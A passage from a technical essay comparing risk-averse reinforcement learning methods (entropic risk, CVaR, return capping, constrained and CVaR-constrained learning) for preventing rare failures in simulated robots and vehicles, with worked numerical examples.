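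At the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, balancing the pole indefinitely is worth 100 points. With $\beta = 1$ the network would have to output $e^{100} \approx 3 \times 10^{43}$, which is too large for standard 32-bit floating-point numbers. With $\beta = -1$ it would have to output about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Negative $\beta$ also makes the output shrink as the policy improves, so the critic has to distinguish good policies from excellent ones using values that are all close to zero.

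The results fit this arithmetic. For negative $\beta$, the value estimates and gradients were almost zero, and learning was unstable. For positive $\beta$, both were orders of magnitude larger than those of a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard risk-neutral algorithm. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy.

### A critic that works with logarithms

Granados and Pacheco's risk-sensitive exponential actor-critic, or rsEAC, keeps the same squared error but never computes $Z$. Its critic outputs a number $Q$ that stands for $\log Z$, and $Q/\beta$ is the entropic value in points. Write $x$ for the critic's current output and $y = \beta r + Q(s')$ for its target. The gradient of the squared error is then proportional to

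$$e^x\,(e^x - e^y)\,\nabla Q.$$

The next step is to take the larger exponential out of the bracket, which gives $e^{x + \max(x,y)} f(x,y)\,\nabla Q$ with

$$f(x,y) = \operatorname{sgn}(x-y)\,\big(1 - e^{-|x-y|}\big).$$

Here sgn is 1 when the output is above the target and −1 when it is below, so the sign of $f$ determines the direction of the critic's update. The value of $f$ always lies between −1 and 1. If the critic outputs −200 and the target is −198, then $f = -(1 - e^{-2}) \approx -0.86$, which is usable, and the numerical problem comes entirely from the other factor, $e^{-398}$.

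To control that factor, the algorithm computes the exponent $m = x + \max(x,y)$ for every sample in a mini-batch, then subtracts the largest $m$ from all of them if $\beta$ is positive, or the smallest if $\beta$ is negative. This rescales the whole batch without changing the relative weights. The algorithm then clips the result to a fixed range, which was −5 to 5 in the simulated-robot experiments.

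Clipping changes the relative weights and limits how much a rare disaster can count. With negative $\beta$, no sample can weigh more than $e^5 \approx 148$ times as much as the lightest one. A critic learning the value of a single state can still learn the value of −54 in the example above, because a loss with probability 0.01 needs a relative weight of only about 100. For the failure that loses 1,000 points once in 10,000 episodes, at $\beta = -0.01$, the same critic would settle about 1.5 points below the ordinary return, while the exact measure is 116 points below it. Real mini-batches mix many states, so the exact limit will differ, but clipping seems to weaken the measure where it would otherwise respond most strongly to rare failures.

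The rest of the algorithm follows TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), a widely used method for continuous control. TD3 trains two critics and uses the more pessimistic one in the target, because a single critic tends to overestimate. Since rsEAC's critics output values multiplied by $\beta$, the pessimistic choice for negative $\beta$ is the larger output. (The paper's pseudocode has the smaller output for both signs, which would be the optimistic choice for a risk-averse agent.)

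The actor, the network that chooses actions, is deterministic. For a policy that picks actions at random, the gradient contains another exponential, $e^{\beta(Q_\beta - V_\beta)}$, where $Q_\beta$ and $V_\beta$ are the entropic values of an action and of the state. For a deterministic policy, Granados and Pacheco derive a gradient that needs only the slope of the critic with respect to the action, so the actor changes its action in the direction that increases $Q/\beta$. The algorithm explores by adding random noise to its actions during training. It learns from stored experience and drops one hard-to-estimate term from the gradient. Granados and Pacheco prove that the policy still improves under small steps, but their proof covers only policies that store a separate action for every state.

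On CartPole, the log-domain critic with the normalised and clipped gradient learned an optimal policy at all four values of $\beta$. This is good evidence that the method fixes the numerical problems, but it does not show whether the method makes an agent more cautious. CartPole is deterministic, so a policy that earns the highest return is best at every $\beta$.

Jonnalagadda and colleagues stabilise the critic differently, by replacing the logarithm of the average with a lower bound that uses a learned model of the next state. This avoids exponentials, but they acknowledge that, once the model is accurate, the critic learns ordinary values for a reward of $\beta r$ minus $\gamma$ times the entropy (unpredictability) of the next state. For a risk-averse agent $\beta$ is negative, so dividing by it to return to the original reward scale turns that deduction into a bonus for unpredictability,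 which is the opposite of caution. Their risk-averse agent did keep farthest from the edge in a cliff-walking task, but moves in that task always succeed, so the only randomness came from the agent's own choice of moves.

### The cliff grid

Granados and Pacheco check the direction of the effect in a ten-by-ten grid. The agent must walk to a goal beside a cliff, and with probability 0.2 a move takes it to a random neighbouring cell. It loses 1 point per move and 10 points for falling off the cliff, which ends the episode. The agent stores a separate $Z$ for every cell and action, which rules out errors from a network. It trains for 50,000 episodes.

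With negative $\beta$ the agent took a longer path away from the cliff, and with positive $\beta$ it took the shortest path, along the edge. With $\beta$ close to zero it took the risk-neutral route. At $\beta = -10$ the estimated values exploded, and the agent could no longer reach the goal.

They attribute the failure at $\beta = -10$ to numerical instability, but the objective may also be a cause. If one particular slip has a probability of 0.05, an agent with $\beta = -10$ values a move at no more than $\log(20)/10 \approx 0.3$ points above the outcome of that slip. It therefore plans almost as if the worst slip were certain, and on that assumption it can never be sure of reaching the goal. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.85, an agent that wanders forever loses at most $1/(1-0.85) \approx 6.7$ points, less than it would lose in one fall. Staying away from both the cliff and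 the goal could then be close to optimal.

Su and colleagues give a one-state example in which exact arithmetic does not help. In a numerical version, a process loses 1 point per step and continues with probability 0.9, so its mean return is −9. At $\beta = -0.1$ its entropic value is about −29. At $\beta = -0.11$ it is minus infinity, because the exponential penalty grows faster with each step than the probability of reaching that step shrinks. If every available policy has this problem, the objective cannot rank them.

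The data needed also grows exponentially. For the version that applies the measure at each step, with rewards between 0 and 1, Bahrami and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to guarantee a near-optimal policy scales with $e^{|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}$, apart from less important factors. An earlier lower bound rules out slower growth in the worst case. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor is about 3 for $\beta = -0.01$ and 22,000 for $\beta = -0.1$. Better numerics cannot remove this requirement, which applies even to an algorithm that can query a simulator from any state.

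### Choosing β

Granados and Pacheco say that the exponential is inherently unstable and that their remedies may not be enough in every setting. They also say that the user has to tune $\beta$ for each task. For their simulated robots, which they tested with noisy rewards, they chose among −0.05, −0.01 and −0.0025.

Entropic value at risk, which Su and colleagues favour, avoids the tuning. The user sets a risk level $\alpha$, as for CVaR, and the measure uses the $\beta$ that gives the highest value after subtracting $\log(1/\alpha)/|\beta|$. This removes the dependence on reward units. Entropic value at risk can differ greatly from CVaR, although Su and colleagues describe it as a close approximation. For the policy with the one-in-a-hundred loss, at $\alpha = 0.1$, entropic value at risk is about −60 and CVaR is −1.

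Jonnalagadda and colleagues instead propose training a risk-neutral policy first, measuring the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of its returns, and setting $\beta = \rho\,|\mu|/\sigma^2$, where $\rho$, between −1 and 1, expresses the preference for risk. For the same policy, $\rho = -1$ gives $\beta \approx -0.074$ and an entropic value of about −38, so the rare loss can dominate the result even within the permitted range. They recommend checking whether higher-order terms of the expansion are large compared with the variance term, and in this example the next term is more than twice as large. The check works only if the measured runs include the loss. A hundred runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and if ordinary returns vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the rule would then allow $\beta$ to be as low as −10.

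## The case for counting only the worst outcomes

CVaR's only setting is the fraction of worst episodes to average, so there is no $\beta$ to fit to the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies CVaR by ten and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Good luck cannot count against a policy either. Policy B, which returns 10 or 30 with equal chance, lost to policy A's constant 10 under a variance penalty. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the two tie, because the worst tenth of B's runs all return 10. (A tie is still hard on B, which never does worse than A. Keeping some weight on the mean breaks it.)

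Judging a policy by its single worst possible run would also ignore good luck, but it would ignore how likely that run is. Any gait can end in a fall, so a robot that falls once in twenty runs would score the same as one that falls once in a million. Under CVaR, halving the probability of a fall halves the share of falls among the worst tenth of runs. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, note that banking regulation treats CVaR as a gold standard.

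### How much a rare failure can count

CVaR can also be written as the mean return under the worst reweighting of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}[\xi G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

The mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs is the lowest mean an adversary could produce by changing the runs' probabilities, if the adversary can multiply each probability by at most $1/\alpha$ and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The adversary's best strategy is to multiply the probabilities of the worst runs by the full $1/\alpha$. Once those runs make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the original probability, their new probabilities add up to $\alpha \times 1/\alpha = 1$, so every other run gets probability zero.

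Probably the strongest argument for CVaR in physical deployment is that a policy with a good CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ also has a good mean return under any change of conditions that makes no run more than ten times as likely. But as Godbout and Durand point out, such changes only multiply the training probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't cover outcomes that had probability zero in training.

The same cap limits how much a rare failure can affect CVaR. A failure with probability $p$, where $p \le \alpha$, makes up at most $p/\alpha$ of the tail. If all other runs have the same return and a failing run returns $L$ points less, the failure lowers the mean by $pL$ and CVaR by $pL/\alpha$. The table uses $p = 0.001$ and $L = 1{,}000$.

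| α | Failure's share of the tail | Points CVaR loses | Episodes needed to get 5 in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 100 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR multiplies the weight of a rare failure by at most ten. A faster gait that earns 11 extra points in every run would therefore score higher, even if it broke the robot once in 1,000 runs and lost 1,000 points each time. If the same loss occurred once in 10,000 runs, CVaR would subtract 1 point, while the entropic measure at $\beta = -0.01$ would subtract 116.

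An engineer can raise the cap by lowering $\alpha$, but then needs more data. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* compares guarantees for a version of CVaR that applies the measure at each step. The number of samples in these guarantees grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so moving from the worst tenth of outcomes to the worst hundredth multiplies it by 100. These are upper bounds, and a given task may need fewer samples. The growth is still much slower than the exponential growth that the entropic measure requires.

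### Learning from the worst episodes

The most direct way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes and learn only from the worst of them. With $R_i$ for the return of run $i$, $\omega_i$ for the direction that makes its actions more likely, and $\hat q$ for the cut-off return in the batch, the gradient that Tamar, Glassner and Mannor derived in 2015 is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\, R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\,\omega_i.$$

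No term in the bracket is positive, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat each bad run, in proportion to how far that run fell below the cut-off. The cut-off appears because the tail always holds a fraction $\alpha$ of runs. When a bad run leaves the tail, a run at the cut-off replaces it, so the gain is the difference between those two runs.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the algorithm learns from only the worst five episodes in a batch of 50. If it uses the fifth-worst return as the cut-off, that episode's term is zero, so only four episodes affect the policy. A failure with probability 0.001 per episode appears in about one batch in 20. In the other 19, the algorithm learns from slow or clumsy episodes. When the failure appears, its shortfall of 1,000 points outweighs everything else in the batch, much as it would under a variance penalty.

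### A critic that predicts quantiles

Armengol Urpí and colleagues avoid discarding runs by training a distributional critic. Their network takes a state $s$, an action $a$ and a level $\tau$ between 0 and 1. It outputs $Z(s,a;\tau)$, the future return that a fraction $\tau$ of continuations do not exceed. For each recorded step, the algorithm draws two levels $\tau$ and $\tau'$ at random and computes the error

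$$\delta = r + \gamma Z(s',a';\tau') - Z(s,a;\tau).$$

Quantile regression then penalises errors unequally. A prediction that is too low costs $\tau$ per point, and one that is too high costs $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$, overestimates cost nine times as much as underestimates, so the network lowers its prediction until only a tenth of the targets fall below it. (The algorithm also smooths the penalty for small errors.)

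The actor uses only the low quantiles. It draws levels between 0 and $\alpha$, averages the critic's predictions at those levels, and changes its action in the direction that raises the average. The critic trains on every step of every run, including good runs and old data.

Counting only the worst outcomes can still miss a rare failure. If a situation leads to failure once in 1,000 times, the failure may affect only the quantiles below 0.001. An actor that samples quantile levels between 0 and 0.1 draws one below 0.001 about once in 100 draws, so an update based on a few dozen draws will usually miss the failure. The critic must also be trained on enough failures to estimate those lowest quantiles accurately.

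A simpler kind of distributional critic predicts only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the return and assumes a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is then always $\mu - 1.755\,\sigma$, whatever the real shape of the tail:

| Returns | α | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 30 with equal chance | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10, or −100 once in 100 runs | 0.1 | −1 | −10 |
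| 10, or −100 once in 100 runs | 0.01 | −100 | −20 |
| Full throttle in the speed-limit car | 0.1 | 16 | 19 |

When a large loss is rare, the Gaussian estimate is too pessimistic about the worst tenth of outcomes and far too optimistic about the worst hundredth. The formula is also just a penalty on standard deviation, so it again marks policy B down for its good runs. In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn that such models can obscure the lower tail when returns are skewed or have several peaks. Their planning method stores sampled returns instead.

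The algorithm that chose full throttle in the car task used a Gaussian critic, which Armengol Urpí and colleagues say underestimated the variance. A Gaussian critic describes the whole distribution of returns by its mean and variance, so it has no separate estimate of the worst returns to correct such an error.

### Blindness to success

Learning only from bad runs can also stop a policy from learning at all. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a maze with a guarded shortcut. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a maximum loss of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, averaging 32, if the agent takes the shortcut. The shortcut has the higher mean return, but a longer route has the higher return in the worst 5% of runs.

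Early in training, many runs wandered, reached neither the guard nor the target, and returned exactly −32. In most batches these runs filled the whole worst twentieth, so $R_i - \hat q$ was zero for every run in it, and the gradient was zero too. The agent took the long route in up to half of its episodes, but the algorithm learned from none of them because their returns were too high to fall in the worst twentieth. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. They prove that if a quarter of runs share the same lowest return, training on the worst twentieth of 400-episode batches has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of escaping the zero gradient within a million updates.

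Their algorithm, CeSoR, combines two remedies. Soft risk starts training with $\alpha = 1$, so that the policy learns from every run, and lowers it steadily to the target over the first 80% of training. Cross-entropy sampling makes difficult conditions more frequent, here by raising the guard's presence and fee, and learns which conditions produce the worst returns. It then weights each run by how likely its conditions are in reality compared with the altered sample. The failure therefore appears more often in training but still counts for its true share of the tail. (In practice CeSoR limits these weights to between 1/5 and 5, so conditions that it over-samples more than fivefold keep some extra weight.)

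In the maze, the algorithm learned to take the long route only when it used both soft risk and sampling. With soft risk alone, it learned a policy that took the shortcut, and sampling alone did not reduce its blindness.

In the driving experiment, which is closer to physical danger, a car had to stay close behind an erratic leader. The leader braked hard with probability 0.002 at each of its 20 decisions, so this happened in about 4% of episodes. Training targeted the worst 1% of runs, and CeSoR reduced the average penalty in those runs by 28% compared with the other methods. It kept a greater distance from the leader and avoided the risk-neutral driver's rare crashes. Plain CVaR training did worse than risk-neutral training even on the worst 1%.

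This is good evidence that CVaR training can prevent a simulated crash caused by an uncommon event. But the event's probability is four times the fraction of outcomes in the tail, and the sampler could make the event more frequent because the designers had given hard braking its own parameter. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, object that many applications do not allow this kind of control over the environment.

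One proposed policy mixes a risk-neutral component with an adjustable one and learns how much to use of each in each state. The idea is that a driver needs caution only in some places and can otherwise just follow the road. All the runs can train the risk-neutral component, which also steers the policy away from aimless wandering. In a maze, the learned mixture relied on the adjustable component mainly near the start, where the safe and risky routes separate.

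### Caution over an episode and caution at each step

A plan is time-consistent if the choices that look best at the start still look best when the time comes to make them. Optimizing the CVaR of the whole episode does not guarantee a time-consistent plan.

Suppose a delivery robot earns a 20-point bonus if the lift is waiting, which happens half the time. It then chooses between a quiet corridor, which always earns 5 points, and a busy one, which earns 0 or 20 with equal chance. The engineer has set $\alpha = 0.5$, so CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes. Before the run, that worst half consists of the cases in which the robot misses the lift. They average 5 points if it then takes the quiet corridor and 10 if it takes the busy one, so the best plan is to take the busy one. But if CVaR is recalculated after the robot misses the lift, the worst half of the remaining outcomes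 averages 5 points in the quiet corridor and 0 in the busy one, so the quiet corridor becomes the better choice.

Neither choice is obviously wrong for safety. The original plan is risk-neutral after bad luck because all of those runs are already in the tail. After good luck, a loss counts only if it brings the total below the cut-off, which is 20 points under the best plan. Once the robot has the bonus and the quiet corridor is ahead, it is sure of 25 points, so it could lose 5 on the way without affecting the plan's score. This is worrying if those points stand for a damaged arm.

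The alternative is nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step to the value of the next state. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that nested CVaR is time-consistent, so the best action depends only on the current state. Trinh and colleagues chose it for their planner and proved that the error in the planner's estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of simulated runs.

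Nested CVaR, however, no longer describes any particular fraction of episodes. When $\alpha = 0.1$, it can increase an outcome's probability up to tenfold at each step, and these increases multiply across steps. Take a crash that requires three mishaps in a row, each with probability 0.1. The crash has probability 0.001, but nested CVaR gives it a probability of 1, because each mishap fills the worst tenth at its own step. If a single event with probability 0.001 causes the same crash, it makes up only 1% of the worst tenth. How cautious the policy is therefore depends on how the designer divides time into steps. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes nested policies as harder to interpret and often too conservative.

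With a distributional critic, the actor commonly picks the action with the best CVaR of future return at each state, as Armengol Urpí and colleagues' does. Lim and Malik showed by counterexample in 2022, as Luo and colleagues recount, that this can miss both the best policy for the whole episode and the best nested policy. It did no harm in the speed-limit car task, where driving slowly is best under either objective. But in tasks where luck early in a run should affect later choices, an engineer who sets $\alpha = 0.1$ this way cannot say what the policy optimises.

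Lim and Malik's correction adds the reward collected so far to what the agent observes. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that they do not prove that their method converges. The idea of tracking the running total is sound, however, and goes back to Bäuerle and Ott in 2011. It relies on another formula for CVaR,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_y \left\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(y - G,\, 0)\big] \right\},$$

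where the best $y$ is the cut-off return. For a fixed $y$, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below $y$. This is an ordinary average, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it once the agent knows its running total.

Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to track the current risk level instead, which is easier to compute with because it always lies between 0 and 1. Hau and colleagues found a counterexample in 2023. Godbout and Durand explain that the method fails because it chooses the worst reweighting separately at each state and risk level, and these choices may not fit together into one reweighting of whole episodes. The resulting value is never lower than the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. Godbout and Durand also construct a task in which no single policy that tracks the risk level is best for every starting level, and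 recommend training a separate policy for each.

*Burning RED* (2024) partly avoids the conflict in tasks that never end. It optimises the CVaR of the reward at individual steps, which becomes time-consistent in the long run. But this measure looks at steps one at a time, not whole episodes, so a long series of small losses may never enter the tail.

### Using the runs above the cut-off

Several recent methods try to learn from good runs without rewarding good luck. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every run but lower any return above a cap $C$ to $C$, and train the policy to maximise $\mathbb{E}[\min(G, C)]$. They prove that if $C$ equals the cut-off return of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises this capped mean also maximises CVaR. This follows from the formula with $y$, because minimising the average shortfall below $C$ is the same as maximising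 the capped mean.

Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm moves it gradually towards the current policy's cut-off. It also sets a minimum cap, usually just above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. This keeps some runs below the cap even when the worst ones are all equally bad, which gives the algorithm something to learn from.

Mead and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the guarded maze, in which the agent loses a point for each step it wanders, for up to 161 steps. All six training runs with return capping found the safe route. They also built a CVaR version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Two of its six runs found the safe route, one settled on the shortcut, and three never learned to reach the goal. No run with the original CVaR gradient reached the goal. In a road-navigation task, the PPO version did about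 as well as return capping, but only with two failed runs out of eight left off the main plot.

Performance depends heavily on the minimum cap. In the mazes, setting it to the theoretically correct value gave the worst results, because the policy settled on the shortcut before it found the long route. A lower cap made the agent indifferent to route length at first, so it kept exploring. In a simulated lunar landing, the low setting was unreliable, and Mead and colleagues instead set the cap to the CVaR of a risk-neutral policy, but training that policy took 400,000 extra steps. Luo and colleagues' mixture policy became risk-neutral on the same task.

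Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add the gradient for a randomly chosen quantile below $\alpha$ to the usual CVaR gradient. The objective stays the same because CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below $\alpha$. Unlike CVaR, a single quantile can be optimised by a step-by-step recursion that tracks the quantile level along with the state, so the policy can learn from every recorded step.

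Luo and Delage compared the methods over ten training runs on a maze, a lunar landing and a balancing pendulum, in each of which the hazard is a random reward. Their method was the only one that reliably learned to avoid the hazard and still earned high returns on all three. Return capping also earned high returns in the maze but did not find the safe route in every run. Luo and Delage gave it the theoretically correct cap, which Mead and colleagues had found to work worst in mazes, so the comparison may understate how well return capping can perform. The plain CVaR gradient failed in the maze, where each update used 20 episodes. At $\alpha = 0.1$, only two of those episodes are in the tail, and one of them is at the cut-off. Luo and Delage acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that the quantile part of their method converges from an arbitrary starting policy.

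Muni and colleagues return to the running total. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent gets no reward until the episode ends, when it pays for its whole shortfall below $y$. This makes it hard to learn which action caused the shortfall. Muni and colleagues instead charge each step for the shortfall it adds:

$$\tilde r_t = \max(y - R_{t-1},\, 0) - \max(y - R_t,\, 0),$$

where $R_t$ is now the total reward after step $t$. (This is the version without discounting.) The charges add up to the same final shortfall, apart from a constant. With $y = C$, this is exactly the reward that return capping assigns to each step. The main difference is that Mead and colleagues estimate one cap during training, while Muni and colleagues learn values for a whole grid of targets and then pick the best target for each $\alpha$. A single training run therefore serves every risk level.

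Muni and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater, and does not always move as intended. As $\alpha$ fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and it switched to a longer, safer route at around $\alpha = 0.5$ to $0.6$. At small $\alpha$, it had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. The method stores a separate value for every combination of position, action and running total, and they have not yet tried it with neural networks. Rounding the running total also introduces an error whose bound grows as $1/\alpha$, so the rounding must be ten times finer to give the same guarantee for the worst hundredth of outcomes as for the worst tenth.

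## The case for pricing or limiting failures directly

Variance penalties, the entropic measure and CVaR all leave the return unchanged and alter how training averages it. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) object to measuring risk through the return. In their example, the return measures a chemical plant's yield, but the danger depends on the plant's state, because the plant may explode if its temperature or pressure passes a threshold. They therefore define risk as the probability that a run enters an error state, which is any state the designer has marked as dangerous.

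Geibel and Wysotzki's main experiment controls a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller sets the outflow at each of 16 steps and is penalized by the squared difference from an ideal outflow of 0.8. The inflow is random, and the level in the tank has to stay between 0.25 and 0.75. Holding the outflow at 0.8 returns 0 in every run, the best possible return, with no variance. But with the inflows they specify, the level goes out of bounds in roughly four runs in ten. Geibel and Wysotzki tried an earlier risk-averse algorithm, by Neuneier and Mihatsch, and found that its risk setting made no difference. CVaR would not help either, because even the worst tenth of runs return 0 when the outflow is held at 0.8. Their own controller kept the probability of leaving the range below 0.1, but its outflow was about 0.035 away from the ideal in a typical step.

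The example is a slightly unfair test of risk-averse methods, because the reward doesn't depend on the tank's level. A designer could add a penalty for leaving the range, but would then have to decide how large to make it.

### What a crash should cost

In the speed-limit car task, full throttle takes 23 steps, 12 of them with a 0.2 probability of a penalty. If the penalty is $P$ points instead of 25, the mean return is

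$$370 - 230 - 12 \times 0.2 \times P = 140 - 2.4P.$$

The fastest drive within the limit accelerates for 10 steps and then cruises for 20. It returns $370 - 300 = 70$ every time. Of these two policies, a risk-neutral agent prefers the slow one once $P$ passes about 29. (A car that cruises for one step at the limit before accelerating again still arrives on step 23, with only 11 risky steps. Including that policy raises the threshold to about 32.)

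The agent loses 10 points for each step of driving, so the task's 25-point penalty equals two and a half steps of delay, which is far too low to represent a crash. The car task is therefore weak evidence that preventing crashes requires a risk-averse objective, since a slightly more realistic penalty would also have slowed an ordinary agent down.

One good objection to pricing failures is that nobody can state the true cost of a catastrophe. Geibel and Wysotzki think it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in the return when human lives are at stake. They add that a large negative reward doesn't tell the designer how likely the failure still is. But the objection also applies to CVaR, which needs the loss in points too. At $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR can give a death up to ten times more weight, which helps little if an engineer has underpriced it by a factor of a thousand.

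A second difficulty, which risk-averse training shares, is that a large penalty does not make failures appear more often in training. Suppose a failure happens once in 10,000 episodes and loses a million points. It lowers the mean return by 100 points but gives the return a standard deviation of about 10,000. Estimating the mean with a standard error of 10 points would then take a million episodes.

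Large penalties also distort an ordinary critic's predictions, because training on squared error changes each prediction in proportion to its error. With a step size of 0.001, one such failure lowers the predicted return by 1,000 points, when the correct reduction is 100. The prediction then takes about 2,300 failure-free runs to recover to the correct level. In a neural network, the same update can also make predictions for other situations less accurate.

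Distributional critics have an advantage when failures carry very large penalties. The quantile loss that Armengol Urpí and colleagues use grows only in proportion to the error when the error is large, so a penalty of a million points moves a prediction no further in one update than a penalty of 1,000. The critic still needs enough failures in its training data.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

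Constrained reinforcement learning keeps failures out of the reward. Each step produces a reward for the task and a separate cost for anything the designer counts as unsafe. With $C$ for the total cost of an episode and $d$ for the limit, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of entering an error state. They show that this probability equals the expected total penalty if entering an error state incurs a penalty of 1 and ends the run, and everything else incurs 0. A designer can therefore set a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs without deciding how to weigh a failure against reward.

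The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit back into a price and let training find it. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is now the number of points charged per unit of cost. The algorithm improves the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, measures the average cost $\hat C$ of recent runs, and updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

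$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\big).$$

The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

In the car task, suppose each penalty counts as one unit of cost instead of 25 lost points, and the limit is an average of 1.2 penalties per run. Full throttle averages 2.4, so $\lambda$ rises until it passes 29 and the slow drive becomes the better policy. The cost then drops to zero, and $\lambda$ starts to fall. If these were the only two policies, no fixed value of $\lambda$ would produce an average of 1.2. The best way to meet the limit would be to choose between them with a coin toss before each run.

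*Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a similar example. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. For a limit of 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. But the penalised sum $\cos x + c \sin x$ always has its minimum at one of the two ends. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit. If $c$ is above 1, it is at $x = 0$, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ as large as possible. Reinforcement learning can partly avoid this problem, because randomly mixing policies can give results between the two extremes. Paternain and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best penalty weight then gives the same optimal value as the constrained problem, as Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues recount in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning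 with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025).

A limit in the objective does not protect the machine during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need separate safeguards. It also describes constrained policy optimization (CPO), which checks the cost before each update. CPO picks the change in parameters $\Delta\theta$ that most improves the estimated reward, subject to

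$$\mathbb{E}[C] + b^{\top}\Delta\theta \le d$$

and to a cap on how far the policy may move. Here $b$ is the estimated gradient of the cost, so the check is only as good as that estimate.

### Limits on the tail of cost

The coin-tossing car meets its limit even though half of its runs are as reckless as before. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) quantify this weakness in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*. When costs are never negative, a policy with an average cost of $d$ can have an average cost of up to $d/\alpha$ in its worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. They use a cost limit of 25 on Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated driving, navigation and running tasks. A policy could meet that limit on average with no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth.

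The remedy is to require $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$, which limits the average cost of the highest-cost runs instead of the average over all runs. The designer still defines what counts as a failure.

A CVaR constraint adds nothing to an ordinary constraint on expected cost when all failures are equally costly. If a run costs 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, its CVaR at level $\alpha$ is $p/\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. Requiring a CVaR of at most 0.01 at $\alpha = 0.1$ is then the same as requiring $p \le 0.001$, which an ordinary constraint can impose directly. A CVaR constraint is useful when costs vary in size, as when collisions happen at different speeds, or build up over a run.

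Keswani and colleagues use the same training loop with CVaR in place of the average. They update the multiplier from the worst recent episodes rather than the critic's prediction, because a critic that underestimates the tail early in training would keep the multiplier too low. They also prove that the critic's error in CVaR is at most $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ times its root-mean-square error across all quantiles, or ten times that error at $\alpha = 0.01$.

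Lee and colleagues extend the idea to optimized certainty equivalents, a family of risk measures with the form

$$\rho(X) = \min_t \big\{\, t + \mathbb{E}[g(X - t)] \,\big\}$$

for a loss $X$. Choosing $g(u) = \max(u, 0)/\alpha$ gives CVaR, and other choices give the mean and the entropic measure. With $t$ fixed, this is again an ordinary average. Lee and colleagues use PPO and replace the reward $r$ at each step with

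$$r + \lambda\left[\,d - t - \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(v - t,\, 0)\right],$$

where $v$ is the quantity to limit, such as speed. After PPO has trained a policy, the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ and $t$ and starts the next round. The constraint covers the worst steps, not the worst episodes.

On four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, this method had zero cost in its last ten evaluation episodes, while unconstrained PPO had average costs of 38 to 207. Reward rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in the pushing task but fell in the other three. In the button-pressing task, it fell from 24.3 to 2.6, so the agent seems to have avoided the hazards mostly by not doing the task. Since the baseline had no constraint, the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from limiting the tail specifically, rather than from having any limit. The method is also slow, because each update of $\lambda$ and $t$ needs a nearly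 optimal policy.

### Average limits and tail limits compared

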